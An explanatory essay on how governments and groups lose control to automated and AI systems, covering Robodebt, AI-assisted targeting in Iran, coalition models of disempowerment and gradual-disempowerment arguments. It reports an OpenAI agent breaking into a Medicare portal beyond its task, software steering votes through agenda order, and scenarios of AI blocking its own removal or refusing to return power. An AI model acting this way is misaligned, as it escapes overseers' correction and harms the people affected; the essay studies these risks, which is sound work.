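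2. The software divides A$20,800 by 26 and assumes that she earned A$800 in every fortnight of the year.
3. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$200. On A$800 she would have been entitled to A$300 less.
4. The software calculates that she was overpaid by A$300 for 13 fortnights, which makes a debt of A$3,900. With a 10% penalty, the bill is A$4,290.

She owes nothing. The method works only for people who earn the same amount all year. Social policy professor Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the later inquiry and found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

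Before Robodebt, officials used averaging only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. They also examined each file and used their legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, according to passages reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the recipient received an income figure and had to disprove it or face a debt. The student might have had to find payslips that were several years old.

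*Accountability and justice* estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims. In 2019 the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful. The scheme failed even to recover money, because a year later the government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, according to The New Daily (2023), and cancelled every debt that relied on averaging.

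A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. According to SBS, the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal". In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she described averaging as "patently unreliable" when officials had no other evidence. She had expected to find out how such a method became government policy, and was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

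People outside the department did check the software's results. Tribunal members rejected averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that the government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019. The inquiry heard that officials had ignored advice about whether the scheme was legal.

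It is therefore hard to say that ministers lost control of Robodebt, because they could have stopped it in any of those years and chose not to. Parliament more plausibly lost control, because it had passed rules about what people were entitled to and the department's software applied a different rule to hundreds of thousands of them. Before the scheme, one official might have applied the wrong rule while a colleague applied the right one, but the software made the same mistake every time.

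### Decisions at the speed of war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's strikes averaged about one target every 86 seconds. The two countries had help from the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that uses AI to combine intelligence and support command.

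This average does not show how long anyone spent on a target. If 50 teams worked in parallel, each could have spent 72 minutes on every target it handled. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets months or years earlier. The pace fell to roughly 400 targets a day over the rest of the first month, perhaps because the first day used up a prepared list.

A commander who wanted to review every strike personally would have had, on average, less than 87 seconds for each, working without a break. Senior officers and elected leaders could therefore control the strikes only through people and systems they trusted and through rules set in advance, like a trading firm's limits on its losses.

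They also have to choose the right goal. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to produce as many high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Nearly nine months after the attack, Iran was still striking US forces in the region. Wiener's example of a machine that wins by the rules of a war game but harms the country was an extreme version of this problem.

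On the first day of the war, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). How much AI was responsible is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. It also reported, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, that faulty intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI contributed. Erfan (2026) summarises these findings, but the article's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates them.

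However, the retired US general David Petraeus said that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Petraeus and Bloomberg's sources could both be right. Someone may have approved the strike but relied too heavily on the recommendation, as one would expect from automation bias.

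It is also unclear whether more time would have saved the school. Years before the war, an intelligence analyst noticed that the site, once thought to be military, had changed, and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official targeting database, so commanders never received the information. This account also comes from Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by a Russian state outlet in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Shafirko, 2026). If it is correct, a slower reviewer with the same database could have made the same mistake, but one with time to order a new satellite image might have noticed the school.

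The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing what the reviewers saw and how long they took. It began an investigation in March, and members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon still had not published them in late October. Until it does, the public cannot tell whether anyone had more than formal control of this strike.

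Little evidence so far supports one possible defence of military AI, that it makes strikes more accurate overall even if it sometimes contributes to a terrible error. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians.

### Suppliers a state cannot inspect or replace

Governments buy much of their software from companies, often foreign ones, and many politicians now call for "digital sovereignty" in response. In *Was heißt digitale Souveränität?* (2022), Glasze, Odzuck and Staples point out that sovereignty involves both a legal right to rule and the power to do so. A state can therefore keep its legal right while losing some of its power, just as an official can.

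In a chapter of the same book, Max Tretter reviews 85 academic publications that treat digital sovereignty as a form of control. He adopts the philosopher Luciano Floridi's definition of control as the ability to influence something and how it develops, and to "check and correct for any deviation". On this definition, a state that can neither examine nor change a system has little digital sovereignty over it, whatever the contract's terms.

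Suppose a health ministry uses a company's AI model to answer citizens' questions about assisted dying. The company's rules determine what the model will discuss and how. If the company changes those rules, the ministry's advice changes too, even though no minister or parliament chose the change. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) calls this "normative centralization", because choices about values pass from elected officials to the model's developers. The ministry could look for another supplier, but switching may be too difficult if only a few companies make good enough models and its staff have built their work around this one.

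In 2026 Australia discovered how much a government can depend on a company for information. The main events appear in documents that the government tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out:

- *19 June:* OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.
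- *By 12 August:* OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review covering billions of agent runs.
- *10 September:* OpenAI emailed an address that the agency responsible for Medicare provides for tip-offs from the public. Nobody noticed the email that day.
- *11 September:* The agency's security staff found it during a daily check of the inbox.
- *15 September:* They confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

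The prime minister's office learned of the breach about three months after it happened and nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information.

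This is an unusual example of dependence on a supplier, because the agent was not working for the Australian government. Switching to an Australian AI company would not have prevented the breach, but a more secure portal might have. The government was also slow to react to the email, though it could have been warned 83 days earlier. The records of what the agent had done belonged to OpenAI, so the government did not know anything was wrong with the portal, even though it had full legal authority over it.

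### When automation gives a state more control

States have often gained control through new ways of recording and sorting information. Glasze and colleagues cite historians who connect the rise of the modern territorial state to precise maps and official statistics, which became widespread in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A government that knows where people live can tax them, vaccinate them and build schools for their children.

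*The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2025) compares Estonia, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom, and argues that shared digital infrastructure helps governments to collect data, use it in decisions and deliver better services, provided its parts work together. Estonia, for example, has a platform called X-Road for exchanging data. Robodebt might have worked with better data. Given the student's actual pay for each fortnight, similar software could have calculated that she owed nothing, and identified people who had been overpaid.

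Engin and colleagues say that humans keep most of their control when software only applies fixed rules to standard information under close supervision, as in automated tax processing. Robodebt shows how much this depends on supervision. Its software did little more than divide and subtract, but it applied an unlawful rule for years.

More control for the state can also mean less for its citizens. The term "digital sovereignty" first appeared in China and Russia, where, according to Tretter, it described authoritarian efforts to close off digital space and bring it under state control. Censorship and digital border controls are two of the four main forms of digital control he finds in the literature. A government that automates its censorship may get exactly what it wants, while its citizens lose a way to find out what it is doing and to organise against it.

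Even a democratic state can gain and lose control through the same software. Robodebt gave a department more power over hundreds of thousands of people by letting it demand money from them without first checking their pay with their employers. Parliament, whose rules the department was supposed to be applying, had less control over what those people received.

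## Can a group's loss of control be measured?

A benefits office can check whether it has lost control by comparing its error rates with those of earlier years, but a committee or a parliament often makes decisions that have no correct answer. One could instead measure who can settle those decisions, and how this changes as software takes over some of the work.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose a way to do this. Their report for RAND, an American policy research organisation, draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into joint decisions. (The same theory has other uses here. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply it to how the public could have a say at several stages of an AI system's development.)

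### Decisive coalitions

A *decisive coalition* is a set of members who can settle the outcome if they agree. It is *minimal* if removing any member would leave the rest unable to do so. When three friends choose a restaurant by majority vote, any two of them form a minimal decisive coalition. All three are also decisive, but not minimal, because two could still decide without the third. If one friend always chooses, that friend alone is a minimal decisive coalition.

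Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning who belongs to them. They describe three ways in which AI can reduce people's collective agency:

- *Human disenfranchisement:* fewer people have a role in the decision. (Bales uses the word in a much broader sense.)
- *AI enfranchisement:* AI systems gain decision-making power, which changes the composition of the decisive groups.
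- *AI agenda control:* AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a group is from that state.

### An invented committee

Suppose a town's five-person committee awards arts grants by majority vote. Any three members can award a grant, so there are ten minimal coalitions of three people.

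If two members retire and the town leaves their seats empty, any two of the remaining three can award a grant, so there are three minimal coalitions of two people each. If everyone but the chair leaves, the chair alone is the only minimal coalition, and the committee has reached the end state without any AI joining it.

Now suppose the town keeps five seats but gives two of them to AI systems. There are still ten minimal coalitions of three, but only one is all human. Six contain one AI and three contain two. The change shows up only in the composition of the coalitions, not in their number or size.

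How much the three remaining people can do depends on how the AIs vote. Each person can vote yes or no, so there are eight possible patterns of human votes.

| How the AIs vote | Human yes votes needed | Human patterns that carry the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 3 | 1 of 8 |
| One yes, one no | 2 | 4 of 8 |
| Both yes | 1 | 7 of 8 |

If the people are unanimous, they win whatever the AIs do. In the other six patterns, two AIs that vote together decide the result. Two human members who always voted together would have the same power, so the reason to worry about AIs in particular is how they are likely to behave. Two copies of one model that read the same application may agree far more often than two people would, and a supplier that updates the model could change both votes at once.

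A sceptic could say that this is a complicated way to count seats. People hold 60% of the seats, and the average number of people in a minimal coalition has fallen from 3 to 1.8, which is 60% of its original value. When all members have equal votes, these two percentages will always match.

The method is more informative when the rules give members unequal power. Suppose the town replaces only one person with an AI, but requires the AI's approval for every grant as a precaution against fraud. Each of the six minimal coalitions now consists of the AI and two of the four people, so the people can no longer award a grant by themselves. They still could when the committee had two AIs without a veto.

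### Winning without a vote

Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), considers agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms, because people may never learn about the options an AI has left out. But an AI that chooses the order of the votes can also determine the result without leaving out any options.

Suppose three councillors, also invented, have money for one project:

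| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | pool | library | bus route |
| Ben | library | bus route | pool |
| Cara | bus route | pool | library |

Ana and Cara prefer the pool to the library. Ana and Ben prefer the library to the bus route, and Ben and Cara prefer the bus route to the pool. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described cycles like this in the eighteenth century.

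If the councillors vote on two options and then put the winner against the remaining one, the option that enters last always wins:

| First vote | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| library beats bus route | pool beats library | pool |
| bus route beats pool | library beats bus route | library |
| pool beats library | bus route beats pool | bus route |

Software that schedules the votes can therefore determine any result without casting a vote. Every minimal coalition consists of two councillors, so anyone who looked only at the votes would conclude that people were fully in control.

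The councillors might realise what the software is doing. If the pool enters last, Ben, who likes it least, can vote for the bus route in the first round instead of the library. The bus route then survives and beats the pool. However, if the software accounted for all three councillors thinking ahead in this way, it could still get any result by choosing a different order. The bus route wins if the pool enters last, the pool wins if the library does, and the library wins if the bus route does. The software needs good information about what the councillors want and how they will vote.

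Cycles also cannot occur among three voters if the options lie on one scale, such as how much to spend on the library, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, covers such "single-peaked" preferences. Even then, software can change the result by leaving out an option. If the councillors favour €1 million, €2 million and €3 million respectively, €2 million beats either alternative. But if their briefing omits €2 million, they will choose one of the other two sums.

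Governments already use AI for work where this could happen. According to the Revolving Door Project, an American advocacy group critical of the Trump administration's use of AI, US agencies use AI tools to sort public comments on proposed rules. Their use does not show that the tools have changed any rule. An agency could investigate by having people re-sort a random sample of the comments and checking whether officials would have seen different arguments.

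### Coleman's measure of the power to act

The American sociologist James Coleman had already studied how a group's rules affect what it can do. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, measured how easily a body can reach a decision. If a body has *n* members who each vote yes or no, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of votes. If *w* of these carry a motion, the body's power to act is

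A = w / 2ⁿ

The original five-person committee has 32 possible voting patterns. Ten have three yes votes, five have four and one has five, so a motion passes in 16 of the 32 and A is one half. If the committee had to be unanimous, a motion would pass in only one pattern, and A would be about 3%.

Coleman found that the UN Security Council's voting rules had nearly immobilised it from the start, and that enlarging it made this worse. A resolution originally needed seven of 11 votes, including those of all five permanent members. Of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes for and against, 57 (2.8%) met this requirement. Since the Council was enlarged to 15 members, a resolution has needed nine votes, again including those of the permanent five, and 848 of the 32,768 possible combinations (2.6%) meet this requirement.

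Coleman also distinguished two powers of an individual member, which Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, explains. The power to *prevent* action is the share of successful votes that would have failed if that member had switched to no. The power to *initiate* action is the share of failed votes that would have succeeded if that member had switched to yes. For the invented committee, the results are:

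| | Committee's power to act | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal members | 16 of 32 (50%) | 6 of 16 (38%) each | 6 of 16 (38%) each |
| Four people and an AI with a veto | 11 of 32 (34%) | AI: 11 of 11 (100%); each person: 3 of 11 (27%) | AI: 11 of 21 (52%); each person: 3 of 21 (14%) |

The veto gives the AI total power to stop grants, but much less power to get one approved. Britain and the United States faced a similar trade-off when they were designing the International Monetary Fund. The Americans held 33% of the votes and wanted major decisions to need 80%, so that they could block any they disliked. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, replied in 1943 that this would limit America's power to make changes as much as it increased its power to stop them. Leech finds that under the later 85% rule for special decisions, the United States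 had total power to prevent action, but almost no power to initiate it. Likewise, people who kept a veto over an AI system could stop it from doing things, but the veto would not help them much to get what they wanted done.

Coleman's measure does not detect the change that worries Moon and Boudreaux. When two AIs replace two people under majority rule, a motion still passes in 16 of the 32 voting patterns, because the formula does not account for what kind of member casts each vote. A high score also does not mean that a group has much control. Leech recounts Coleman's example of farmers beside a stream, any of whom can pollute it without asking the rest. With five farmers, 31 of the 32 patterns lead to pollution, so the group has great power to pollute, but each farmer has very little power to prevent it.

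Both Coleman's formula and the coalition counts describe what the rules allow. Coleman's formula gives every pattern of votes equal weight to reflect each member's right to vote either way, not to predict how anyone will vote. Coleman accepted that the rules alone could not predict behaviour, though they can help to predict it.

### Who belongs to the group?

To count coalitions, an analyst needs a list of members. The grants committee has one, but many automated decisions do not. The loan officer, for example, can confirm or overrule the bank's software. Under the bank's rules she decides alone, so the only minimal coalition is one person. But if she has confirmed every recommendation for two years, an analyst might say that the software has joined the group, or even replaced her. The analyst might also add the head of lending, who can switch the software off, and the supplier, who can change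 how it works. Depending on who or what is listed, the same office could count as wholly human, partly human or wholly automated.

One solution is to include every person and system that would have changed the outcome by choosing differently. But the analyst cannot learn this from the rules and would have to find out how people behave, which would make the measure much less simple. A less ambitious solution is to fix the list of members once and use it every year. The absolute figures would remain debatable, but a steady fall in the number of all-human coalitions would be hard to dismiss. Boudreaux also puts more weight on trends than on any single reading.

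The method fits some decisions badly, no matter how an analyst draws up the list. Robodebt sent demands to hundreds of thousands of people, and nobody voted on any of those demands. An analyst could examine the all-human group that adopted the scheme, but would learn little about who controlled what an individual student was asked to repay.

### Influence that leaves no trace in the votes

Even when it is clear who belongs to a group, its members may cast all the votes while an AI system determines most of what they decide. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 professional analysts who specialise in working out cause and effect from data. Each analyst used an AI agent to study a dataset and then recommended whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) identifies the agent as the company's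 Claude Code.

Along the way, the analysts faced four choices of method, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts, who did not know about the coin flip, chose the favoured option 86% of the time; with no influence from the agent, the figure would be 50%. When the researchers later asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

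The evidence about the final recommendation is weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to give the recommendation that the agent was randomly assigned to favour, but this result was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on the four methods correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues studied individuals, whereas members of a committee might challenge one another more. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and good arguments from a colleague might also have persuaded some of the analysts.

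Still, each analyst was the only member of the deciding group under the rules of the exercise, so a coalition count would not have revealed a problem. Interviews would not have helped much either, because so few analysts mentioned the agent.

Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If a committee overrides 2% of recommendations, the advice may be excellent or the members may have stopped reading it.

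The town could avoid this problem by borrowing the coin flip. When two grant decisions are equally defensible, the software could argue for one chosen at random, and the town could record how often the committee agrees. Agreement about 50% of the time would suggest that the software has little influence, and 90% would suggest a great deal. The members should agree to the test beforehand, although they may then read the advice more carefully than usual. The test would also be unsuitable for cases with a right answer, since half of the advice would be wrong. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decision-making, and a test like this might be a useful addition.

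### Does counting humans capture control?

Counting humans can overstate people's control. If a dictator decides everything, the only minimal coalition is entirely human, even though nobody else has any control. Counting can also understate people's control, as when a committee member who is ill tells an AI exactly how to vote, checks its votes every evening and can reverse them. She still controls her vote, but she would not be counted.

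The end state is ambiguous for a similar reason. A human jury that must be unanimous has only one minimal coalition, all the jurors, and it is decisive for every verdict. Few people would call this a loss of human agency. The number of coalitions therefore means little without knowing their size and composition.

A more serious difficulty is that a group can settle a vote and still not get what it voted for. In the imaginary country whose housing law had no effect on mortgage approvals, every member of parliament was human, so every decisive coalition was human too. Coalition counts measure control over the decision, but practical control also depends on what happens afterwards.

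Some AI design researchers start from results instead. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) relates people's power to their ability to bring about whatever conditions they might want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) combines individual power scores across a population, and suggests that one could define a group's power by the shared goals it can reach. This is close to practical control. The way the paper combines scores also deals with the dictator, because adding one all-powerful person to the population leaves the total unchanged, so that person's power cannot make up for everyone else's lack of it.

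The drawback is that someone has to work out which goals people could reach, including goals they are not pursuing. The 2025 paper assumes an AI with a decent model of how the world responds to actions. No such model may exist for housing policy, since officials in the imaginary country could not tell which system was keeping approvals flat. A town could more easily pick a few goals, such as paying grants within a month or funding more projects in poor districts, and check every year whether the committee's decisions achieve them. Coalition counts would then help explain a failure by showing whether people had lost the votes or had won them to no effect.

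None of these scores shows by itself whether a loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore distinguishes people's effective influence at a given time, scored from 0 to 1, from the estimated probability that they will keep or regain meaningful influence. In the version of the grants committee with two AIs, people often lose votes, but the three of them can remove the AIs at the next meeting if a majority can change the rules. In the version with one AI whose veto also covers rule changes, the AI could block its removal even if all four people voted for it.

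## Could the loss build up until it cannot be reversed?

A society could lose control without making an obvious mistake, such as a committee giving an AI a veto over its own removal, if each step made sense to whoever took it but the steps together left people too weak to go back. AI safety researchers call this *gradual disempowerment*. The best-known version of the argument is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The argument has since reached mainstream news, for instance in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

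Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone or attempting the kind of takeover that Bales doubted.

### The argument step by step

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy.
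2. Another reason is that these systems cannot run without people. A government needs citizens to do its work, pay its taxes, fight its wars and mostly obey its laws without being forced, so even a dictator cannot neglect them completely.
3. AI can remove this need. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. AI may eventually do almost anything they could move on to.
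4. Competition punishes those who hold back. A company that insists on human approval loses business to faster rivals, and a country that relies on human soldiers and planners falls behind one that does not.
5. Losses in the economy, in culture and in the state reinforce one another.
6. In the end people have too little influence left to win any of it back.

The fourth step can begin before AI is ready to do the work. If students expect AI to do a job, fewer of them train for it, and employers then need the AI because they cannot find trained people.

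The fifth step is that when one part of society goes wrong, the others may fail to correct it. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence laws and public attitudes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to do the same. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that people with less money pay for fewer independent newspapers, think tanks and universities, which could tell them what was going wrong. Culture may also lose a safeguard. Ideas that badly harmed the people who held them used to die out with their communities, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas.

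In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks, and economic growth hides the change. In the more severe form, *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them.

Some critics doubt the first step. The Effective Altruism Forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that the framework depends on institutions now serving people well enough for corrective feedback to work. If they do not, society may already be unable to notice the problem and respond. The starting point would then be worse, but AI would also be destroying less than the argument assumes.

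### From taxes to votes

Suppose a government collects €100 billion a year, €80 billion from taxes on people's wages and purchases and €20 billion from taxes on company profits. If a tenth of the population stopped working and spending in protest, the government would lose about €8 billion a year.

AI then takes over most jobs and the shares reverse: AI companies pay €80 billion and ordinary people pay €20 billion. The same protest now costs the government €2 billion. A single company that pays a quarter of the AI companies' taxes could cost it €20 billion by moving abroad. The finance minister has less reason to spend on schools, because educated workers no longer bring in much tax revenue, and more reason to listen to that company.

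The government could use the AI taxes to pay every citizen an income. Nobody would go hungry, but citizens would now depend on the government much more than it depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, since citizens would then rely on the continued goodwill of a state that Pettit would call a kind master.

The main evidence for this chain comes from "rentier states", whose governments live mostly on oil or similar revenue and so have less need to listen to their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, overstates the comparison by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Saudi citizens are a better example of relative disempowerment, because they are fairly well off on average but do not elect their national government.

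Norway is a counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. If Norway stayed democratic because democracy came before oil, other countries with strong institutions may keep them when AI starts to fund their governments. *Position* urges governments to pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive to care for citizens, although a government funded by such taxes would also depend on AI for its revenue.

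The chain also leaves out votes. Retired people pay little tax on wages and do not serve in the army, yet politicians court them because they vote. To stop votes from mattering, a government would have to rig or ignore elections, and it has always needed willing police and soldiers to do that. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove that need too, by automating surveillance and force. The argument therefore depends more on who or what staffs the security services than on who pays the taxes.

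### Two models with a threshold

Two mathematical models from 2026 suggest that people's dependence on AI could pass a threshold, after which dependence leads to more dependence. If it instead grew slowly and evenly, people would have time to change course. Nobody has observed either model's threshold in the real world.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, track people's own capability, *H*, and the share of their work they delegate to AI, *D*. Both run from 0 to 1. The model rests on three assumptions, which are that learning builds on what people can already do, that it takes practice, and that people forget what they do not use:

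dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which happens at rate α and only through the work people still do themselves. The second part is forgetting, at rate β, which grows with delegation. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people relearn a skill from almost nothing. In a second equation, delegation rises when the AI's capability, *K*, exceeds people's own, and rises faster when others are delegating too.

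Suppose a team of translators has a capability of 0.9. If an AI has a capability of 0.8, the translators have little reason to use it, and they keep their skill. If the AI has a capability of 0.95, they start to delegate, practise less and get worse, which widens the gap and leads them to delegate more.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people at many levels of AI capability. When AI capability was below 0.80, people ended with more than 0.80 of their own full capability. They ended with 0.59 when AI capability was 0.85, 0.16 when it was 0.90, and 0.05 when it was 0.95. Human capability fell most steeply at an AI capability of about 0.85, and this point ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 when the researchers varied their assumptions. They call this the enrichment paradox, because a better tool leaves its users less capable without it.

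The evidence behind the model is much weaker than these figures suggest. To estimate how fast people forget, Park and colleagues used four cases: students who had practised with GPT-4, the colonoscopy study from Poland, drivers who use GPS, and airline pilots. They fitted one number to one observed decline in each case, so a close match was almost guaranteed. They also fitted the model to 102 average scores in the PISA school mathematics tests from 15 countries, using internet use as a proxy for delegation. The fit was close, but having internet access is very different from handing one's work to an AI, and the pandemic and changes in teaching also affected the scores. The researchers say the data support the rates of forgetting but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

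In a comparison of AI models with human experts on four professional and academic tests, GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023. If the threshold were real and the tests measured capability fairly, the world would have crossed it years ago. The model could still be right, because people may take a long time to lose their skills, but the threshold cannot serve as an early warning.

The claim that the loss is practically irreversible also needs correcting. Park and colleagues estimate that recovery from near zero takes roughly 1/(αε). But under their equation, if delegation stops completely, capability rises from zero to one half in about 4.6/α, because learning speeds up as skill returns. With a learning rate of 0.1 a year, that is 46 years instead of 1,000. Their sensitivity test fits the shorter figure better, since making ε 25 times smaller lengthened recovery less than threefold. People in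 this model stay trapped mainly because they never want to stop delegating while the AI is better than they are. Making them do a fifth of their tasks unaided helps, but at an AI capability of 0.9 it raises their final capability only from 0.16 to 0.31.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, ask what happens to knowledge that people share. A farming village can illustrate their model:

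1. A farmer who tries out seeds learns what suits her own field. She also learns a little about the local pests, which she passes on to her neighbours.
2. An AI starts to tell each farmer what to plant in each field. The advice is good, so farmers run fewer trials.
3. Each farmer's harvest may improve at first. But the village learns less about pests, a loss that no farmer takes into account when deciding whether to run a trial.
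4. The less the village knows in general, the less a farmer can learn from a trial of her own, so farmers run even fewer.

The village's shared knowledge can settle at a high level or at zero. The more accurate the AI's advice, the more shared knowledge the village needs at the start to avoid falling to zero. Above a certain level of accuracy, shared knowledge falls to zero however much the village starts with. Advice can therefore be too accurate for the farmers' long-run good. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate this level of accuracy.

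The result requires people's effort to respond strongly to incentives, but some people would keep experimenting out of curiosity. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate some knowledge without human effort, part of the shared knowledge survived the collapse. If AI could replace human effort completely, the result might not hold at all. The village would then keep its knowledge of pests, but that knowledge might be in the AI systems rather than in the farmers' heads.

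Early signs of the behaviour in the third step have appeared. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on topics that ChatGPT handles well. The drop in contributions is far smaller than a collapse.

Neither model includes elections, laws or police. At most, they explain how people could become unable to take a task back, but not why a government would stop listening to them.

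### Costly to reverse, or impossible?

Boudreaux gave RAND three reasons why people might not get control back once they had reached the end state of the coalition model:

- AI systems would be in charge and would have to decide to return power.
- People would depend on the systems and might lack the skills to manage without them.
- The systems would be part of so many decision-making bodies that removing them would be very expensive and complicated.

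The last two reasons make the loss harder to reverse, but people sometimes reverse it anyway, as Klarna did when it went back to hiring staff. A country that had lost its tax inspectors could train new ones, perhaps with help from a country that had kept its own. This might take 20 years and a great deal of money, and voters might decide it was not worth it, but it would still be possible.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a much stricter definition of permanent disempowerment, under which humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term future and has no realistic way to regain it. Heavy delegation does not meet this definition as long as people can still replace the systems or change the rules. The paper also requires separate evidence for each step towards a permanent loss. Evidence that clinicians lose skills, for example, does not show that nations cannot recover theirs.

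Only Boudreaux's first reason could make a loss of control permanent by itself, because it involves someone or something that can refuse to give control back. This could be an AI, or a small group of people who owned the systems and whose automated police never disobeyed. Past rulers have fallen when soldiers would not fire on a crowd, but this group would not face that risk.

A loss of control that is expensive to reverse could still become permanent if the expense made people delay for long enough. If a country put off retraining its inspectors for 20 years, someone might by then have the power to block the retraining.

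### Would people simply let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out any way for people to notice what is happening, organise and push back. The objection matters at the fifth step, where losses reinforce one another and nothing restrains them.

Jedlička gives several examples of workers resisting new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. People might even react before the technology arrives, in what Jedlička calls a "social singularity": a social upheaval set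 off by the mere expectation of superhuman AI and strong enough to redirect or stop its development.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a global loss of human control, but the United States, China and the European Union regulate AI in very different ways. If one large region kept people in charge and did well, others could copy it.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider some forms of resistance. They argue that regulation and redistribution can backfire and that automated policing could prevent revolt. They also expect countries that hold back to become poorer and weaker than those that do not. So the disagreement is partly about how strong the pushback would be, which Jedlička does not estimate. Pushback can also fail, as the Luddites' did. Some of the mechanisms on Jedlička's list, such as emotional attachment to AI and the difficulty of abandoning a technology everyone has built around, would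 speed up disempowerment.

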